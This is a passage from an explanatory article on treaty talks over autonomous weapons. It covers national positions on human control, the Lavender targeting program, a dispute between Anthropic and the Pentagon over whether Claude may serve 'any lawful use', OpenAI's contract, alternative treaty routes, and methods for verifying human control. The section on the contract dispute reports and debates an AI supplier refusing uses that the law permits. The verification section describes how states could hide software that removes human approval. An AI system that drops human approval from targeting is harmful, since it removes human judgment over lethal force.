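The American standard of "appropriate" judgment does not require a person to choose each target. The American statement *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020) lists among the possible uses of autonomy a weapon that selects targets when its operator "has not expressly intended to strike a specific target", which is arrangement (e). France maintains that a human must stay in the decision-making loop and rules out fully autonomous weapons, but permits "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's "appropriate control". A French admiral told AFP that the extent of this control depends on the system and the situation, according to Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control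 as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026). French forces might therefore require approval in one situation and only preset limits in another.

Even when a person approves every target, they may exercise little control. According to the Lieber Institute article, operators often spent about twenty seconds reviewing each person proposed as a target by Lavender, an Israeli program used in Gaza. Because a person approved the strikes, a treaty on weapons that attack without an operator's intervention would not cover them. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the Geneva agenda is "very narrow" because it leaves out software that generates targets.

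Diplomats sometimes need vague words to get any agreement, and a later meeting can make them more precise. But vagueness is a serious problem here because the disputed question is who or what chooses the target. If Russia, France and the United States all signed a promise to keep "control and human judgment", each could still send a drone to search a valley for radars and believe it had kept the promise. A treaty that specified whether a person must select the individual object, and for which kinds of target, would settle more of the dispute, though fewer states would sign it.

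### The same dispute in a contract

Early in 2026 the Pentagon had a similar argument with Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use".

Anthropic's case on weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day prove important for national defence. A company knows its model's failures better than most customers do, which is a fair reason for it to refuse a use it considers unsafe.

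Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but that the law and the elected government, not a supplier, should set the limits. This was a serious point, because if each company wrote its own rules of war, officers would have to check several contracts before an operation, and a supplier could withdraw support in the middle of one. The public also has no vote on a company's terms.

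Directive 3000.09 does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, and the law of war has no explicit ban either. "Any lawful use" could therefore include a drone that finds and attacks radars, or even people, by itself, provided officials approved it and the particular attack was legal. Anthropic was asking for a limit that is not in American law.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, then reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Under the wording OpenAI published, its AI will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause resembles Anthropic's restriction but applies only where such a requirement exists. If none covers a particular attack, the clause does not forbid the AI from directing it.

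OpenAI argued that a technical limit gave further protection, because the Pentagon could reach its models only through remote data centres and could not install them on weapons. This limit would stop a model from guiding a drone that has lost its link, but the model could still help to compile a list of targets before the drone took off.

The government punished Anthropic for refusing. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither interim ruling settled whether a supplier may forbid a use that the law allows. Whatever the courts decide,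 a company's refusal has a limited effect if the Pentagon can buy a similar model from someone else.

### Other routes to a treaty

Panama suggested exploring another procedure, under Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties demand a conference on a new protocol. However, the conference may agree on a protocol only with the "full participation" of all the states represented there, and governments have usually read this as requiring consensus. Russia could therefore probably still block a protocol at the conference.

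In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly asked the CCW's parties to complete the experts' elements "with a view to future negotiations". The Assembly could now launch negotiations itself, and no state could veto that decision because the Assembly decides by majority. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is a good precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a consensus conference, and the General Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later.

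A group of willing states could also negotiate a treaty on their own, as governments did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. This would be the quickest way to get a clear text, since they would not need to satisfy Russia or the United States. Løvold thinks treaty supporters will now have to look outside the CCW, but some of them are reluctant. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving them elsewhere, because splitting the work among several forums could deepen divisions between states.

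Neither the General Assembly nor a smaller group of states can make Russia, China or the United States join a treaty. A treaty without them might still influence what other armies buy, and might make it awkward for the American air force to fly certain drones from an ally's base. The mine ban reduced the use and trade of mines well beyond its members. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared Russia, and states that expect to face autonomous drones may decide against joining a new treaty for similar reasons.

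### Checking a rule that software can break

The only difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that attacks unless somebody objects may be a single setting. Suppose a country has secretly changed that setting on 1 per cent of a very large fleet. Inspectors who examined 300 drones at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered drone (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But a clean inspection would not show that the fleet stayed within the rules, because the country could load the forbidden software on the night the inspectors left.

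Governments also have good reason to keep the software secret, because an enemy who reads it may learn how to fool the drone. Türkiye said in September that nothing in the experts' report should require countries to share source code.

Engineers could make cheating harder by adding a separate chip that requires a coded approval for each target before the weapon can be released. Removing the approval step would then mean opening up every drone. But a computer at the ground station could send the codes automatically, so the chip's receipt of a code would not prove that a person had approved the target.

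Another method would help after a suspicious attack without revealing the software in advance:

1. Before deployment, a country computes a digital fingerprint of its drone software. Even a tiny change to the software would produce a different fingerprint.
2. It deposits the fingerprint with a neutral body and keeps the software secret.
3. After a disputed strike, it shows the software to agreed inspectors, who compute the fingerprint again.
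4. If the two match, the country has shown them the version it registered.

The inspectors would still need evidence, perhaps from the wreckage, that the drone was running that version. The country would also have to cooperate, which Russia is unlikely to do over Zaporizhzhia.

Limits on targets and places are easier to check than meaningful human control, and some of the evidence can survive in a drone's wreckage. If the drone's code lists people as a type of target, that is good evidence against a country that has promised not to build weapons that target people. Wreckage reveals less about human control. Nobody can have supervised a drone in flight if it had no receiver, but a receiver does not prove that somebody did.

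The experts' definition could also help, because it depends on what a weapon can do. A drone that needs only a changed setting to attack on its own arguably counts as autonomous already, so its owner would have to take precautions before anyone changed the setting. This makes the loss of the rule on reviewing modified weapons more serious, because an update could give an ordinary drone the same ability without the treaty requiring a new review.

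A country that removes human control from its drones may gain an advantage on the first day of a war. Its rival will want to be able to do the same within hours, and will probably build and test the software in peacetime even if it has promised never to use it. Governments do accept other rules of war that nobody can fully verify. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and armies mostly seem to respect it, but they have also found little need for such lasers.
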